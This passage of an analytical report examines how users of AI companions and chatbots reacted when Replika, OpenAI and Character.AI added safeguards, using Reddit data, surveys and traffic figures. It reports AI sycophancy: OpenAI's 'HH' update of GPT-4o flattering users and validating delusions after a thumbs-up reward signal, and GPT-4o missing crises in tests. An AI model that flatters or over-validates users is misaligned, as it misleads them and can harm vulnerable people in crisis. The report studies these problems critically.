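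The content of the posts is more informative than their number. Users who recommended other apps mostly did so because those apps offered more erotic freedom and looser moderation. Several people left a particular app because of its unexplained changes and unreachable staff, without giving up on AI romance. So at least some users described the kind of move that the departure share is meant to count. The study can't establish how many moved, because 91% of posters posted only once and 97% posted in only one forum, which makes it impossible to follow a person from one app's community to another's.

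The dates on which forums first appear in the data give a rough idea of the timing:

| Reddit forum | First post in the data | Posts in the data |
|---|---|---|
| ReplikaRefuge | 16 February 2023 | 7 |
| Replika_uncensored | 23 February 2023 | 43 |
| ReplikaLovers | 24 February 2023 | 5 |
| Paradot | 28 February 2023 | 14 |
| SoulmateAI | 2 May 2023 | 11 |
| NomiAI | 11 August 2023 | 21 |

Four of these forums first appear within twelve days of one another, shortly after the removal, which doesn't look like a coincidence. But a forum may be older than its first post about a romantic relationship, and these forums have far fewer posts than the 1,655 from the main Replika forum. Three of the four have Replika in their names, so in the first weeks users may have been regrouping around the old product at least as much as moving to a new one.

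Kindroid, another companion app, has no forum in this dataset, but in July 2026 Fabes collected posts from eight companion communities, including 906 about Kindroid, 888 about Replika, 875 about Nomi and 483 about Paradot. These totals are a poor measure of the apps' relative popularity, since Fabes took no more than 100 posts for each search term in each forum. They show that users had several active communities to choose from, but not that those communities' members came from Replika. Fabes put posts about comparing apps or migrating in the same category as posts about changes in a bot's personality and memory. That category held 955 of the 5,504 posts, so the number about migrating must be smaller.

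Two of these apps offer fairly close substitutes for what Replika sold. As of 2026, *Playing Games with My Heart* describes Nomi as offering, like Replika, a one-to-one relationship with a companion the user designs. Paradot lets people talk to characters made by other users and has a "dating space" with detailed role-play scenarios.

### A refuge that closed

A user who leaves for a small competitor may soon have to move again. Soulmate, a companion app whose forum was also a source of posts in the migration topic, shut down months after Replika's change. According to Scientific American, users realised it was in trouble only a few days before they lost access. The researcher Jaime Banks noticed their discussions online and obtained ethics approval for a study within about 24 hours.

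Banks (2024) asked 58 users open-ended questions in the days around the shutdown. Most experienced a complex loss, which they described as a metaphorical or literal death. Some held digital funerals (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn, 2026, *"Death" of a Chatbot*). Most of the 58 coped by saving their companion's persona to recreate it on another platform.

Banks's respondents tried to take some of their shared past with them, which suggests that a determined user can lose less by leaving a companion app. But they had no choice about leaving, whereas Replika's users could still open the app and talk to a companion with the same name and face, so fewer of them may have been willing to start again elsewhere. Banks's respondents also volunteered for a study about losing a companion, so people who deleted the app and forgot about it would have had little reason to take part.

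Soulmate's closure also shows why researchers need to follow people for longer than a few weeks. A researcher counting departures in the summer of 2023 might have recorded a Replika user who moved to Soulmate as having left for good. Months later, that person could have been using a less restricted app, one with more safeguards, no companion app at all, or Replika again.

### Revenue and downloads

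The available business figures are much too coarse to supply the numbers missing from Reddit posts. Sensor Tower's *AI chat applications on iOS*, a market review of the first quarter of 2023, reports that Replika's revenue on Apple devices fell slightly while its downloads increased. It gives no amounts for either, and suggests that revenue may have fallen because of a change in how Replika charged or stronger competition.

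Many people could have left even though revenue fell only slightly. The quarter includes January, before the removal. Someone who bought an annual subscription in November 2022 and stopped using the app in February would not reduce the company's sales until the following November, unless they got a refund. The rise in downloads is also weak evidence that people stayed. Existing users rarely need to download an app again, so downloads mostly count new users, some of whom may have heard of Replika only because of the controversy.

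The company's own figures of 2 million users and 250,000 subscribers come from a single report in March 2023. Without the equivalent figures for January, they don't show how many users Replika lost, so any percentage given for departures is a guess. They also don't show where those users went.

### What complaining achieved

In late March 2023, less than two months after the removal, Kuyda announced that anyone who had signed up before 1 February could switch back to the earlier version. People who joined later would not get the option. She wrote that users commonly described losing their companion's personality and a unique relationship, and that the only remedy was to "give them their partners back exactly the way they were". Replika planned a separate app for romantic relationships, which it would develop with psychologists and relationship experts.

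In Hirschman's terms, this looks like a success for voice. Users complained in public, and the chief executive cited their complaints when she reversed the decision. Cancelled subscriptions, which the company could see but outsiders couldn't, may also have influenced her. Complaints also carry more weight when they come from subscribers who could take their $69.99 a year to a competitor.

Hope of a reversal may have kept people from leaving. Poonsiriwong and colleagues studied Reddit posts about the end of relationships with AI companions and found that users who thought a change was reversible got stuck in cycles of trying to fix it. Those who ended the relationship themselves showed more closure. In the weeks after the removal, Butterworth sometimes saw glimpses of the old Lily Rose before her replies turned cold again. He was still a user when Replika restored the old version, and he switched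 it on. He had also met a woman in California who was mourning her own chatbot, and the two had begun to role-play with each other by text. He thus replaced some of what he had lost with a person, a change that wouldn't show up in a count of users moving between apps.

The day after the announcement, Kuyda said that a "low single-digit percent" of eligible users had switched back, according to the Inquirer's *AI chatbot company Replika restores erotic roleplay for some users*. Many users had probably not heard the news yet, which may explain why so few had switched back after such an outcry. The percentage is also hard to interpret without knowing how many of the eligible accounts were active. If nearly all 2 million users were eligible, 2% would be about 40,000 people, equal to 16% of the number of paying subscribers. A feature that matters little to the average user can therefore still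 matter a great deal to the customers who provide the revenue.

For users who switched back, complaints had removed the safeguard as completely as moving to a competitor would have. A provider that worries only about users leaving could overlook the effect of complaints. Eligibility to switch back depended on when people had joined, not on their age, so the cut-off did not by itself separate adults from the minors the Italian authority was concerned about.

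The cut-off kept the restriction for newcomers, who had no existing companion to lose. This is a reasonable way to limit departures, since it spares the people with the strongest attachment and stops new users from forming the same attachment on Replika. But newcomers who wanted erotic role-play could choose a different app from the start, and they would not be counted among the users who left Replika.

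## OpenAI and GPT-4o, 2025 to 2026

The companion app Replika once ran on OpenAI's models, so OpenAI's staff were arguing about users' attachment to chatbots before ChatGPT existed. Some thought it risky to let Replika use their technology, while others thought adults should be free to do as they liked. The two companies parted ways, and in 2021 OpenAI barred developers from using its tools for adult content. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reconstructs this history from interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. By 2025 the argument was about OpenAI's own product, which had 800 million weekly users.

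### The version that won the test

In April 2025 ChatGPT's default model was GPT-4o. OpenAI's engineers prepared many candidates for an update and used scores for intelligence and safety to narrow them to a handful. They then ran an A/B test, giving different versions to different groups of live users and comparing the results. Four employees said that users preferred the replies from one version, which staff called HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

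In one respect this is better evidence than the choice experiments, because these people used their own accounts for their own purposes and nobody paid them to return. But the published reports don't give the size of the increase in how often they returned. HH also differed from its predecessor in several ways. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) mentions changes to memory and fresher data, either of which could have brought people back.

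OpenAI had also added a reward signal to the model's training, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's replies. The company believes that this and the other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it individually.

Before release, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone tried HH and thought something was off. One member told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that HH was too eager to keep conversations going and validated users in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team opened a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy. OpenAI gave a milder account, saying that some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off but none explicitly flagged sycophancy, and that the company had no release test for it. In both accounts, OpenAI released the model because the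 users in the test had liked it.

OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April. Users immediately complained that ChatGPT was calling them geniuses. When one mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. OpenAI changed the model's instructions late on Sunday to reduce the flattery and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

The complaints don't necessarily contradict the test. The people who complained were a vocal minority, and may have disliked something that the average user enjoyed. Compliments may please people at first but annoy them with repetition. The complaints would also fit Conlon and Schwardmann's idea of a preferred level of sycophancy, if HH exceeded it. But no published figure shows that people used ChatGPT less during those few days. As far as outsiders can tell, the version was good for retention, but OpenAI withdrew it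 because it was embarrassing and potentially harmful.

The version OpenAI restored, called GG, dated from late March and was one of "the last couple of" updates that Sam Altman, the chief executive, wrote had made the chatbot too sycophantic. OpenAI kept it because going back further would have meant losing improvements in maths, science and coding. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases in which people had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, including nine who went to hospital and three who died. These cases can't show how much the flattery contributed, but a less validating model was supposed to reduce this kind of harm.

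### A safer model and the fear of losing users

OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, removing the old model from the menu for most users. GPT-5 was less validating and pushed back against delusional thinking. After protests, OpenAI restored GPT-4o within days, but only for paying customers. Altman said the company would watch how many people used it before deciding when to retire it (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*).

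People who disliked the August change may have objected to less affirmation, to a model that handled their work differently, or to losing the choice. OpenAI made all three changes on the same day, so the increase in negative Reddit posts that De Freitas and his colleagues measured could reflect any of them.

In September OpenAI introduced a safeguard that also affected the restored GPT-4o. According to Wu, the company announced on 2 September that ChatGPT would send some sensitive conversations to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had selected. Later that month Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed that the switch could happen in the middle of a chat about an emotional topic. A subscriber discussing a recipe with GPT-4o might therefore mention her divorce and get the next reply from a different model. Subscribers still had access to GPT-4o but could no longer count on it for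 emotional conversations, where they might value it most.

Turley declared a "Code Orange" in October. In a message to all staff, he wrote that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the new, safer version of the chatbot wasn't connecting with users. Four employees with access to the company's Slack described the message to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. The message linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily users by 5% by the end of the year. In December, Altman declared a "code red". Gizmodo's *OpenAI’s ‘Code Red’ Crisis Memo Teases New Model and Ads in ChatGPT* describes this as an effort to concentrate resources on ChatGPT. Fortune (2025) adds that OpenAI delayed other initiatives, including its advertising plans.

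These messages are good evidence of what OpenAI's managers feared, because they wrote them for colleagues, not the public. They are much weaker evidence of displacement. Users may stay with a model that fails to connect with them, or leave for a rival's model that is simply better. Turley's message, as employees described it, included no count of people who had left because GPT-5 was less affirming.

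OpenAI had begun to loosen its approach by mid-October. Altman announced that the company had been able to mitigate the serious mental health issues, and users could choose a personality for ChatGPT, such as candid, quirky or friendly. OpenAI (2026) says that feedback from people who preferred GPT-4o directly shaped the next two models, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and that users can now also adjust ChatGPT's warmth and enthusiasm.

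In principle, OpenAI can give users a friendlier tone without making ChatGPT agree with them more. A friendly assistant can still tell the user with the restaurant plan that she can't afford the lease. The announcement doesn't include any measure of whether ChatGPT does this as readily in its Friendly style as in the others, so it's unclear whether OpenAI restored only the tone or some of the agreement too. The friendlier tone may also matter less to users than OpenAI hoped. In the experiment by Cheng and colleagues, a warm style didn't make disapproval easier to accept.

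### The adult mode that never arrived

Altman also promised in October that verified adults would be able to have erotic conversations with ChatGPT. This would have undone the restriction OpenAI introduced after its experience with Replika. The company delayed the feature twice and shelved it indefinitely in March 2026 after objections from staff, advisers and investors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026).

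OpenAI's advisory board on wellbeing had unanimously opposed the plan. The company's age checks were also an obstacle. The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags* reports that the checks mistook minors for adults in about 12% of cases, and that ChatGPT had 100 million underage users a week. If the error rate applied to all of them, about 12 million minors could have got access.

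The feature still had no launch date in September 2026, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026), and ChatGPT continued to restrict erotic content. Meanwhile, OpenAI tightened its restrictions for minors. The version for teenagers that it launched in August 2026 must not suggest that it has personal feelings for the user, according to Elgan's *OpenAI built a safer ChatGPT, just not for you* (2026).

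Competition therefore didn't always lead OpenAI to give users more. Abandoning the adult mode was probably easier for OpenAI than removing erotic role-play had been for Replika, because no ChatGPT user lost a feature they already had. Anyone who wanted such conversations could already find them elsewhere, and cancelling the launch wouldn't make users leave in visible numbers.

### The 0.1% who still chose GPT-4o

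On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It explained that most use had shifted to GPT-5.2 and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. The 0.1% figure is the most precise one available on demand for GPT-4o, but it's easy to misread.

It isn't clear how many people OpenAI's 0.1% figure represents. Quiroz-Gutierrez applied it to an estimated 100 million daily users and got about 100,000 people. *OpenAI Retires GPT-4o Model From ChatGPT Consumer App* gives about 800,000, based on ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users. Hill and Valentino-DeVries write that hundreds of millions of people used ChatGPT each day in 2025. If ChatGPT had 300 million daily users and OpenAI meant a share of them, the figure would represent 300,000 people.

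The percentage also includes many people who couldn't choose their model. Thurrott's *OpenAI to Retire Several Older Models From ChatGPT in February* (2026) points out that only paying subscribers could. If one user in 20 paid, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those who could choose, which is still a small minority but 20 times OpenAI's figure.

A daily figure also misses some people who valued the model. Someone who used GPT-4o only on Sunday evenings would not be counted on the other six days, and people who had already left would not be counted at all. By late January, almost six months had passed since OpenAI first removed GPT-4o, and about four since it confirmed that it was routing emotional conversations elsewhere. The 0.1% are the users who stayed through both changes and still chose GPT-4o.

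However, the figure is evidence against the idea that many ChatGPT users badly wanted GPT-4o back. On a given day, about 98% of the people who could choose GPT-4o in the example above used another model. Some probably never looked at the menu, and others may have preferred GPT-4o for conversation but needed a newer model for work. Even so, if many subscribers had felt strongly about GPT-4o, more would have selected it.

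A group this small can still matter a lot for safety. After GPT-5's release, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of its users, or about 1.2 million of 800 million, showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, and that 0.07%, or 560,000, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. No published figure shows how many of these people also used GPT-4o every day. If the overlap was large, the retirement affected many of the users the safeguards were meant to protect, even though it barely changed the company's totals.

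### What the Keep4o movement wanted

People protested on X under the hashtag #keep4o. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English posts from the first nine days, during which OpenAI removed GPT-4o and brought it back. About 27% expressed attachment to the model as a companion or friend, and 13% described depending on it for work or other tasks. Most posts did neither. The posts came from only 381 accounts, so a few dozen frequent posters could have shifted these percentages considerably.

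Complaints about disrupted work often had little to do with flattery. One person used GPT-4o as a partner in a creative business and called its removal without notice a huge blow. Such users had learned the model's quirks and built routines around them, which a new model could disrupt even if it were equally agreeable. But almost half of the posts about depending on the model for tasks also expressed personal attachment.

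Wu covered the movement for much longer, from August 2025 to March 2026. About 40% of the posts clear enough to classify gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o. A post could count towards two reasons.

| Reason for keeping GPT-4o | Share of posts that gave a reason |
|---|---|
| Trust, emotional support or a continuing relationship | 37% |
| Style and quality of its replies | 31% |
| Users' rights and fair treatment | 29% |
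| No equivalent replacement | 28% |
| Public value or social ethics | 25% |
| Personalised help and a shared history of work | 11% |

None of these categories directly measures the demand for affirmation. A person who wrote that GPT-4o understood her would fall under one of the first two, whether she missed a good listener or being told she was right. The categories do suggest that relationships and conversational style mattered more to the protesters than lost work habits did. But they overlap, since 63% of the posts about personalised help also mentioned trust or a relationship.

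Wu used GPT-4o mini to sort the posts. In a trial on 200 of them, five models and one human researcher agreed reasonably well about the main reasons. Wu had not yet run the same check on the posts' overall themes, so the finding that only 2.32% were mainly about alternatives is less secure than the figures in the table.

Many protesters also objected to how OpenAI had made the decision. In about 46% of the posts that made a demand, users wanted the company to explain itself or take responsibility, slightly more than the 42% in which they asked it to restore or keep GPT-4o. In 21%, they opposed changes to the model's behaviour, such as routing. One user in Lai's sample wrote, "I want to be able to pick who I talk to."

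Lai argues that the loss of choice turned private disappointment into collective protest. Posts that explicitly complained of losing a choice were about twice as likely as others to use the language of rights (31% compared with 15%), but were not significantly more likely to express grief or attachment. Only 72 posts made this complaint, however, and part of the difference comes from overlap between the measures, because complaining that a company took away a choice is close to claiming a right to choose.

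Wu found that posting peaked around the February retirement, even though users had two weeks' notice, had been able to try GPT-5 for six months, and had newer models that OpenAI had made warmer. This suggests that surprise and the loss of choice, which those changes should have eased, were not the only causes of the anger in August. The second removal was final, which may have made it matter more to users, and the movement was better organised by then. But notice and a friendlier replacement do not seem to have been enough for the most committed users.

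### Whether empathy fell

Many protesters said that the newer models had lost GPT-4o's empathy. Keeman and Keeman (2026) tested this in *Empathy Is Not What Changed* with 14 scripted conversations about problems such as grief, panic attacks and romantic attachment to an AI. They ran each conversation five times with GPT-4o, the intermediate model o4-mini, and GPT-5-mini, a smaller version of GPT-5. An automated system scored all 2,100 replies from 1 to 10 on six qualities. The empathy score was based on whether a reply recognised, reflected and validated the user's feelings.

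GPT-4o averaged 8.73 for empathy and GPT-5-mini 8.83, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. GPT-5-mini was better at noticing a crisis (9.20 against GPT-4o's 8.41) but worse at avoiding advice it should have left to a professional (9.28 against 9.70).

The gap between the models was much wider at some dangerous moments than on average. In a scenario involving a 17-year-old in acute distress with a history of self-harm, GPT-4o's average score for recognising the crisis fell to 3.6 in the second and third exchanges, whereas GPT-5-mini's never fell below 7.8. In a separate comparison, the child-safety organisation Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford also found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health issues. Users who demanded the old model were thus asking for a model more likely to miss a crisis, though most would have had no way of knowing this.

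These results do not establish that the protesters imagined the change. The researchers told every model to be warm and supportive, which may have removed the difference users had noticed. They also tested GPT-5-mini rather than GPT-5.2, the model people were comparing with GPT-4o when GPT-4o was retired. Average scores were close to 9 out of 10, which left little room for one model to score much higher than another. No human rated the replies, and one of the researchers founded the company that makes the scoring system.

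Keeman and Keeman suggest that GPT-4o's replies were more variable and that users remembered the best ones. This is a guess, and the evidence from o4-mini weakens it, because that model's empathy scores varied even more but it never attracted a comparable following. Keeman and Keeman respond that few people used o4-mini for conversation.

A simpler possibility is that people noticed a loss of affirmation and described it as a loss of empathy. A reply can recognise that someone feels betrayed by her sister without agreeing that the sister is to blame. The test scored recognition but did not separately measure agreement, so sycophancy could have fallen sharply between the two models while the empathy score stayed the same.

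### Where the users went

Most users seem to have stayed. Outsiders can't check OpenAI's statement that use had shifted to GPT-5.2, but it is consistent with the small share of users who still chose GPT-4o. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, the company retired GPT-5.1, one of the two models it had made warmer for these users, from ChatGPT on 11 March, less than a month after GPT-4o. Anyone who had switched to it as a substitute had to adjust again.

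To keep GPT-4o, some users turned to OpenAI's API, which still offered the model to developers building their own software. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that people were using the API to set up their own versions at home. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI killed my favorite AI model* noted in 2026 that GPT-4o had gone from the ChatGPT app on every plan but might still be available through the API or other companies' apps. These users remained OpenAI's customers, directly or indirectly, but avoided the routing that ChatGPT applied to sensitive chats.

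They may not have recovered exactly what they had lost, however. The API version that matched ChatGPT's GPT-4o became unavailable on 17 February, four days after the retirement. Wu writes that the latest fixed version still available in August 2026 dated from November 2024. That was before the spring 2025 updates that Altman called too sycophantic, so a user who tried to recover her old companion could have ended up with a less flattering one.

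Others talked about moving to a competitor. PC Gamer (2026) found people with AI partners advising one another on how to transfer those partners, most often to Anthropic's Claude. Claude was a strange choice for anyone who wanted more flattery, because Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave excessive praise slightly less often than GPT-5.4 did in tests by Vennemeyer and colleagues. Those tests didn't cover romantic conversation, where the two may compare differently. Some of these users were perhaps looking for a good conversational style or a company they trusted more, rather than a more sycophantic model. If they moved to an equally careful assistant, their departures would hurt OpenAI without counting towards the departure share.

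Some users also announced that they were canceling their subscriptions. Futurism's *Not Ready to Say Goodbye* quotes a Reddit user who planned to cancel over GPT-4o's retirement. As with Replika, nobody outside the company knows how many people actually canceled.

Lai found relatively few accounts of migration, and suggests this is because many protesters believed that their companion existed only in GPT-4o. One wrote about a companion called Rui that "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." Someone who believed this could not save the relationship by moving to another service, and could only press OpenAI to reverse its decision. Most of the Soulmate users Banks questioned did try to recreate their companions elsewhere, but they had no hope of saving an app that was about to close, whereas the Keep4o protesters had already won once, in August.

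*GPT-4o Community Impact Survey* (Duchesne and Xu, 2025) is the closest thing to a survey of people who left. In December 2025, Duchesne and Xu collected 645 valid responses through the hashtag and a Reddit forum for complaints about ChatGPT. The respondents included 421 current users of GPT-4o and 124 former ones. Among those who had left ChatGPT, 97% gave routing as a reason and 80% called it the main one. Restrictive guardrails (limits on what the model will say) were a factor for 92%.

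Paying customers could still choose GPT-4o in December, so its final retirement can't explain why these people had left. They blamed a safeguard, and providers worry about losing users for that reason. The measured effect depends on the question, though. When Duchesne and Xu asked how badly routing had disrupted their use of ChatGPT, about 62% of former users chose the answer that it had directly caused them to leave.

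The survey can't show what share of users left. Duchesne and Xu belong to the movement and prepared their report for OpenAI and two state justice departments. They recruited respondents in places where dissatisfied users gather and told them that their answers would support advocacy. The 124 respondents who left therefore prove that some users do leave, and their answers are a useful record of why.

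Of the current users, 55% had also spent time or money searching for alternatives since August. Among those with a disability or health condition, 90% had tried to replace GPT-4o for related needs, and about 95% of those who tried found nothing adequate. They had tested Gemini, Grok, Claude and GPT-5, among others. The 95% probably overstates how hard GPT-4o was to replace, because anyone who had found a good replacement had probably stopped using it and so wasn't in this group.

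Routing also changed what people discussed. About 77% of current users said they had begun to avoid personal or difficult topics. This could be good or bad for them, depending on whether they took those topics to a friend, a less careful chatbot or nobody.

### What OpenAI gained by giving way

OpenAI put users' preferences or return visits first in several decisions. It released HH because test users liked it, restored GPT-4o after protests, and made later models warmer while aiming for 5% more daily users. As far as the public record shows, it based none of these decisions on a measured loss of users to more agreeable models, only on the possibility of one. A provider can weaken a safeguard to prevent departures that would never have happened, and nobody would find out, because they could no longer observe whether users would have left under the stronger safeguard.

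The daily users of GPT-4o were too few to explain the pressure by themselves. Even if there were 800,000 of them, the highest estimate, and all had left, OpenAI would have lost only 0.1% of its weekly audience, far less than the 5% growth it wanted. OpenAI presumably feared that these users' complaints reflected milder dissatisfaction among many more people. It may have been right, but a protest by the most attached users is weak evidence of what other users think.

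When OpenAI restored GPT-4o in August, it gave paying customers about six more months with a model that was worse at recognising a crisis. It then reduced that risk by routing sensitive conversations to other models. This was a reasonable compromise because customers kept the familiar model for most purposes, while a safer one took over where mistakes were most dangerous. But for some of the most attached users, the routing became the reason to leave.

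OpenAI may still have been right to delay retiring GPT-4o. Suppose that 100 attached users would have moved to an uncensored model if GPT-4o had been permanently removed in August, but only 30 did so under the compromise. The other 70 would have spent those months with a flawed model whose provider could still step in during a crisis. The delay also gave people time to get used to the newer models, and by January very few were choosing GPT-4o. However, these numbers are invented, and the real ones could support the opposite conclusion. The delay might equally have deepened the attachment of those who remained, or encouraged them to believe that another protest would work.

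OpenAI can find out part of the answer because it knows which GPT-4o users had their conversations routed, how often, and who cancelled afterwards. If it had first introduced routing for a random half of GPT-4o users, it would also know how many customers left because of the safeguard.

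## Character.AI's ban on open-ended chat for minors

From 25 November 2025, Character.AI stopped anyone it believed to be under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots. These users had no choice, whereas OpenAI's subscribers could stay, complain or cancel when it retired GPT-4o. The reason the younger users lost the feature is therefore clear, an advantage over the Replika and GPT-4o cases, but what they did next is harder to establish.

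A ban and a change of tone also lead different users to look for an alternative. A user who is only slightly annoyed when an assistant becomes less flattering will probably put up with it. A teenager who is banned from open-ended chat has to find another service, get around the ban or stop, even if she was never very attached. The share of users who would leave over a change of tone may therefore differ from the share of these teenagers who moved to another service.

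### The product and the lawsuits

Unlike Replika users, who each design one companion, Character.AI users can chat with as many characters as they like, either choosing ones that other users have made or creating their own. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026) reports that the platform has more than 10 million characters and emails people in the name of new ones to draw them into more chats.

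According to Jones, in *Teens are upset that they can't speak to Character.AI chatbots anymore*, American visitors to Character.AI's website came 26 times a month between August and October 2025 and stayed about 18 minutes each time. ChatGPT's visitors came 13 times and stayed about six minutes. That works out to almost eight hours a month on Character.AI, six times as long as on ChatGPT. The company gave a much higher figure. The Decoder's *Character.ai keeps young people glued to their smartphones* quotes its then chief executive, Karandeep Anand, as saying that users averaged 80 minutes a day, or about 40 hours a month. The two figures probably cover different people, since the lower one excludes the phone app.

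In October 2024 Megan Garcia of Florida sued Character.AI over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, who had spent months in intimate conversations with its chatbots. She argued that these conversations amounted to grooming and sexual abuse (Dupré, 2026, *We Investigated Character.AI and Found a Horror Show. Now It's Bankrupt*). Two families in Texas also sued, alleging that a chatbot had told a child to harm himself and suggested that killing his parents could be a reasonable response to limits on his screen time. By autumn 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission was examining how chatbots from seven companies, including Character.AI, affect children (Nolan, 2025, *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*).

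### What the company announced

Character.AI announced the ban on 29 October 2025. Before it took effect, the company limited minors to two hours of chat a day, then lowered the limit. Afterwards, minors could still make videos, stories and streams with the characters. The company already had a filtered version for teenagers, but in a statement quoted in SiliconANGLE's *After a death and lawsuits, Character.AI will ban teens* (2025), it mentioned concerns about how open-ended chat might affect teenagers "even when content controls work perfectly".

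Jodi Halpern, a bioethicist at the University of California, Berkeley, warned that detaching from a companion chatbot too quickly might leave some children susceptible to self-harm or suicide, according to KQED's *AI Safety Expert Warns Parents to Watch Kids*. Meetali Jain, a lawyer for several of the plaintiffs, called the ban a good first step but raised a similar concern. The company did give some of its heaviest young users a few extra weeks of hour-long chats. In BBC News' *Character.ai to ban teens from talking to its AI chatbots*, the social media expert Matt Navarra said that unless the company built something teenagers still wanted to use, they might move to less safe alternatives.

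SiliconANGLE estimated that the ban would affect about 10% of Character.AI's 20 million users, or 2 million people. This estimate relies on self-reported ages. Anand said that fewer than 10% of users reported being under 18 and that the company did not know the true number, according to Newser's *Chatbot's 'Very, Very Bold' Move* (2025). The estimate therefore excludes minors who signed up as adults, who were also the users the ban was most likely to miss.

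### Staying by passing as an adult

To identify minors, Character.AI introduced a system that estimates age from login details and activity on the platform. Accounts that appeared to belong to adults needed no further check. Users flagged as possible minors could dispute this with a selfie and, if that failed, an identity document. An outside company, Persona, handled both checks. PiunikaWeb (2025) reported on the day the ban took effect that these checks ran only in the United States. Users in Brazil, Canada and New Zealand said they had seen no prompt. Some adults complained that the system had classed them as minors and given them no way to prove otherwise.

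Outside America, a false date of birth could therefore be enough to get around the ban. Hwb, the Welsh government's education site, gives a minimum age of 16 for an account but notes that users enter their date of birth themselves and can easily fake it. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* also describes enforcement as weak and mentions anecdotal evidence that young people still get in.

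So some minors probably stayed and kept chatting, working around the ban much as the restaurant user did with a standing instruction to be encouraging. Character.AI may also show a child who passes as an adult the same content it would show an adult.

### Traffic before and after

Visits to Character.AI's website barely reacted to the ban. DemandSage, which collects business statistics, reproduces monthly estimates from the traffic-tracking firm Similarweb:

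| Month | Visits to the website |
|---|---|
| August 2025 | 179.9 million |
| September 2025 | 185.1 million |
| October 2025 | 185.5 million |
| November 2025 | 181.2 million |
| December 2025 | 191.2 million |
| January 2026 | 194.4 million |

If minors had made 10% of October's visits and all of them had stopped coming, the monthly total should have fallen by about 18.5 million. By January it had instead risen by almost 9 million.

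This makes a mass departure from the website unlikely, but the ban could have worked much better than the totals suggest. The United States accounts for about 21% of the site's traffic. If minors made 10% of American visits and only those visits stopped, the site would lose about 3.9 million visits a month. Visits had risen by 5.2 million between August and September, so ordinary variation could easily hide a change of that size, and holiday visits by adults could hide a larger one. The figures also include minors who came to make stories, and leave out everyone who used only the app.

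Similar monthly figures for rival companion apps would help, but they would not distinguish teenagers Character.AI had excluded from adults who had tired of it.

### The developers who went looking for them

The best evidence on where users went is The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Meet the developers cashing in on AI intimacy* (June 2026). The Bureau reviewed dozens of companion and role-play sites and interviewed four developers. It reports that after the ban, teenagers filled Reddit threads with pleas for alternatives, and small developers set out to attract them.

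Dennis Colley, who launched HereHaven from Canada in January 2026, told the Bureau, "People are leaving Character.AI. I'm totally trying to capitalise on it." Noé Campo, who built Seewa AI in Paris in three weeks, keeps a list of more than 40 Reddit pages where he can promote it, and also uses Discord servers. Minh Luong in London said that users arrived at his site, OpenCharacter, "almost immediately" from Character.AI communities. He said he won the first 10,000 by commenting on a few Reddit posts and paying a handful of TikTok influencers. He later sold the site, which he said had reached 100,000 users.

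| Site | Users, according to the developer | Age limits | Moderation and privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCharacter | 100,000 | Collected no age data | Luong could read chats; users could connect models without safeguards |
| Seewa AI | Nearly 400 | Lists all its characters as over 18 | Campo can read every chat; a moderation tool flags some |
| HereHaven | No total; core users aged about 16 to 25 | Not described | Not described |
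| AICHIKI | No total | Declared minimum of 16, previously 13 | The developer and his wife read flagged content |

All the user numbers come from the developers, who may want their sites to look successful, though Campo's are modest, at 400 users and about $100 a month in revenue. Luong's figure of 100,000 users is harder to judge because the Bureau doesn't say whether it includes people who no longer use the site, or how many joined before the ban. Luong also gave no breakdown by age or previous app.

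Even taken at face value, these numbers are small next to the 2 million people the ban was supposed to affect. If every OpenCharacter user were a minor from Character.AI, its 10,000 early users would be 0.5% of that group and its 100,000 later users 5%. The number of excluded minors who moved could still be much larger, because there are dozens of such sites and the Bureau reports that some users went to big uncensored platforms instead. Other teenagers could have taken their role-play to a general assistant they already had. ChatGPT was already popular with minors and was easier to find than a site with 400 users.

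The Bureau also cites an estimate, from an analysis of 110 companion sites, that people in the UK make 46 to 91 million visits to them each month. Demand is large, but the estimate is too imprecise to show whether users moved there from Character.AI. Suppose 100,000 British teenagers left Character.AI for other companion sites and each visited them 26 times a month, as often as Character.AI's American visitors. They would add 2.6 million visits, far less than the 45 million gap between the low and high estimates. A before-and-after comparison would need a series of much more precise estimates.

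### Protections at the old site and the new ones

The new sites often provide much less protection than Character.AI does now. Many have no age check beyond a tick box. The Bureau found characters built around incest, coercion and self-harm, including one seeking a "perfect suicide partner". OpenCharacter let users bring their own models, including uncensored ones that Luong said would "pretty much say anything". He described most chats as romantic or sexual role-play and the users as "on the younger side", but without age data he couldn't confirm how many users in sexual chats were minors.

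Campo can read every conversation on Seewa AI and see every uploaded photo, although the site tells users that it encrypts all conversations and that these stay between the user and the companion. The site has tagged about a third of the photos as "intimate". A teenager who escapes the age check by moving there therefore gives a stranger access to her private conversations. If a user stays away for several days, an automated system sends an email based on the last conversation, such as "I miss you, is your boss still annoying you?"

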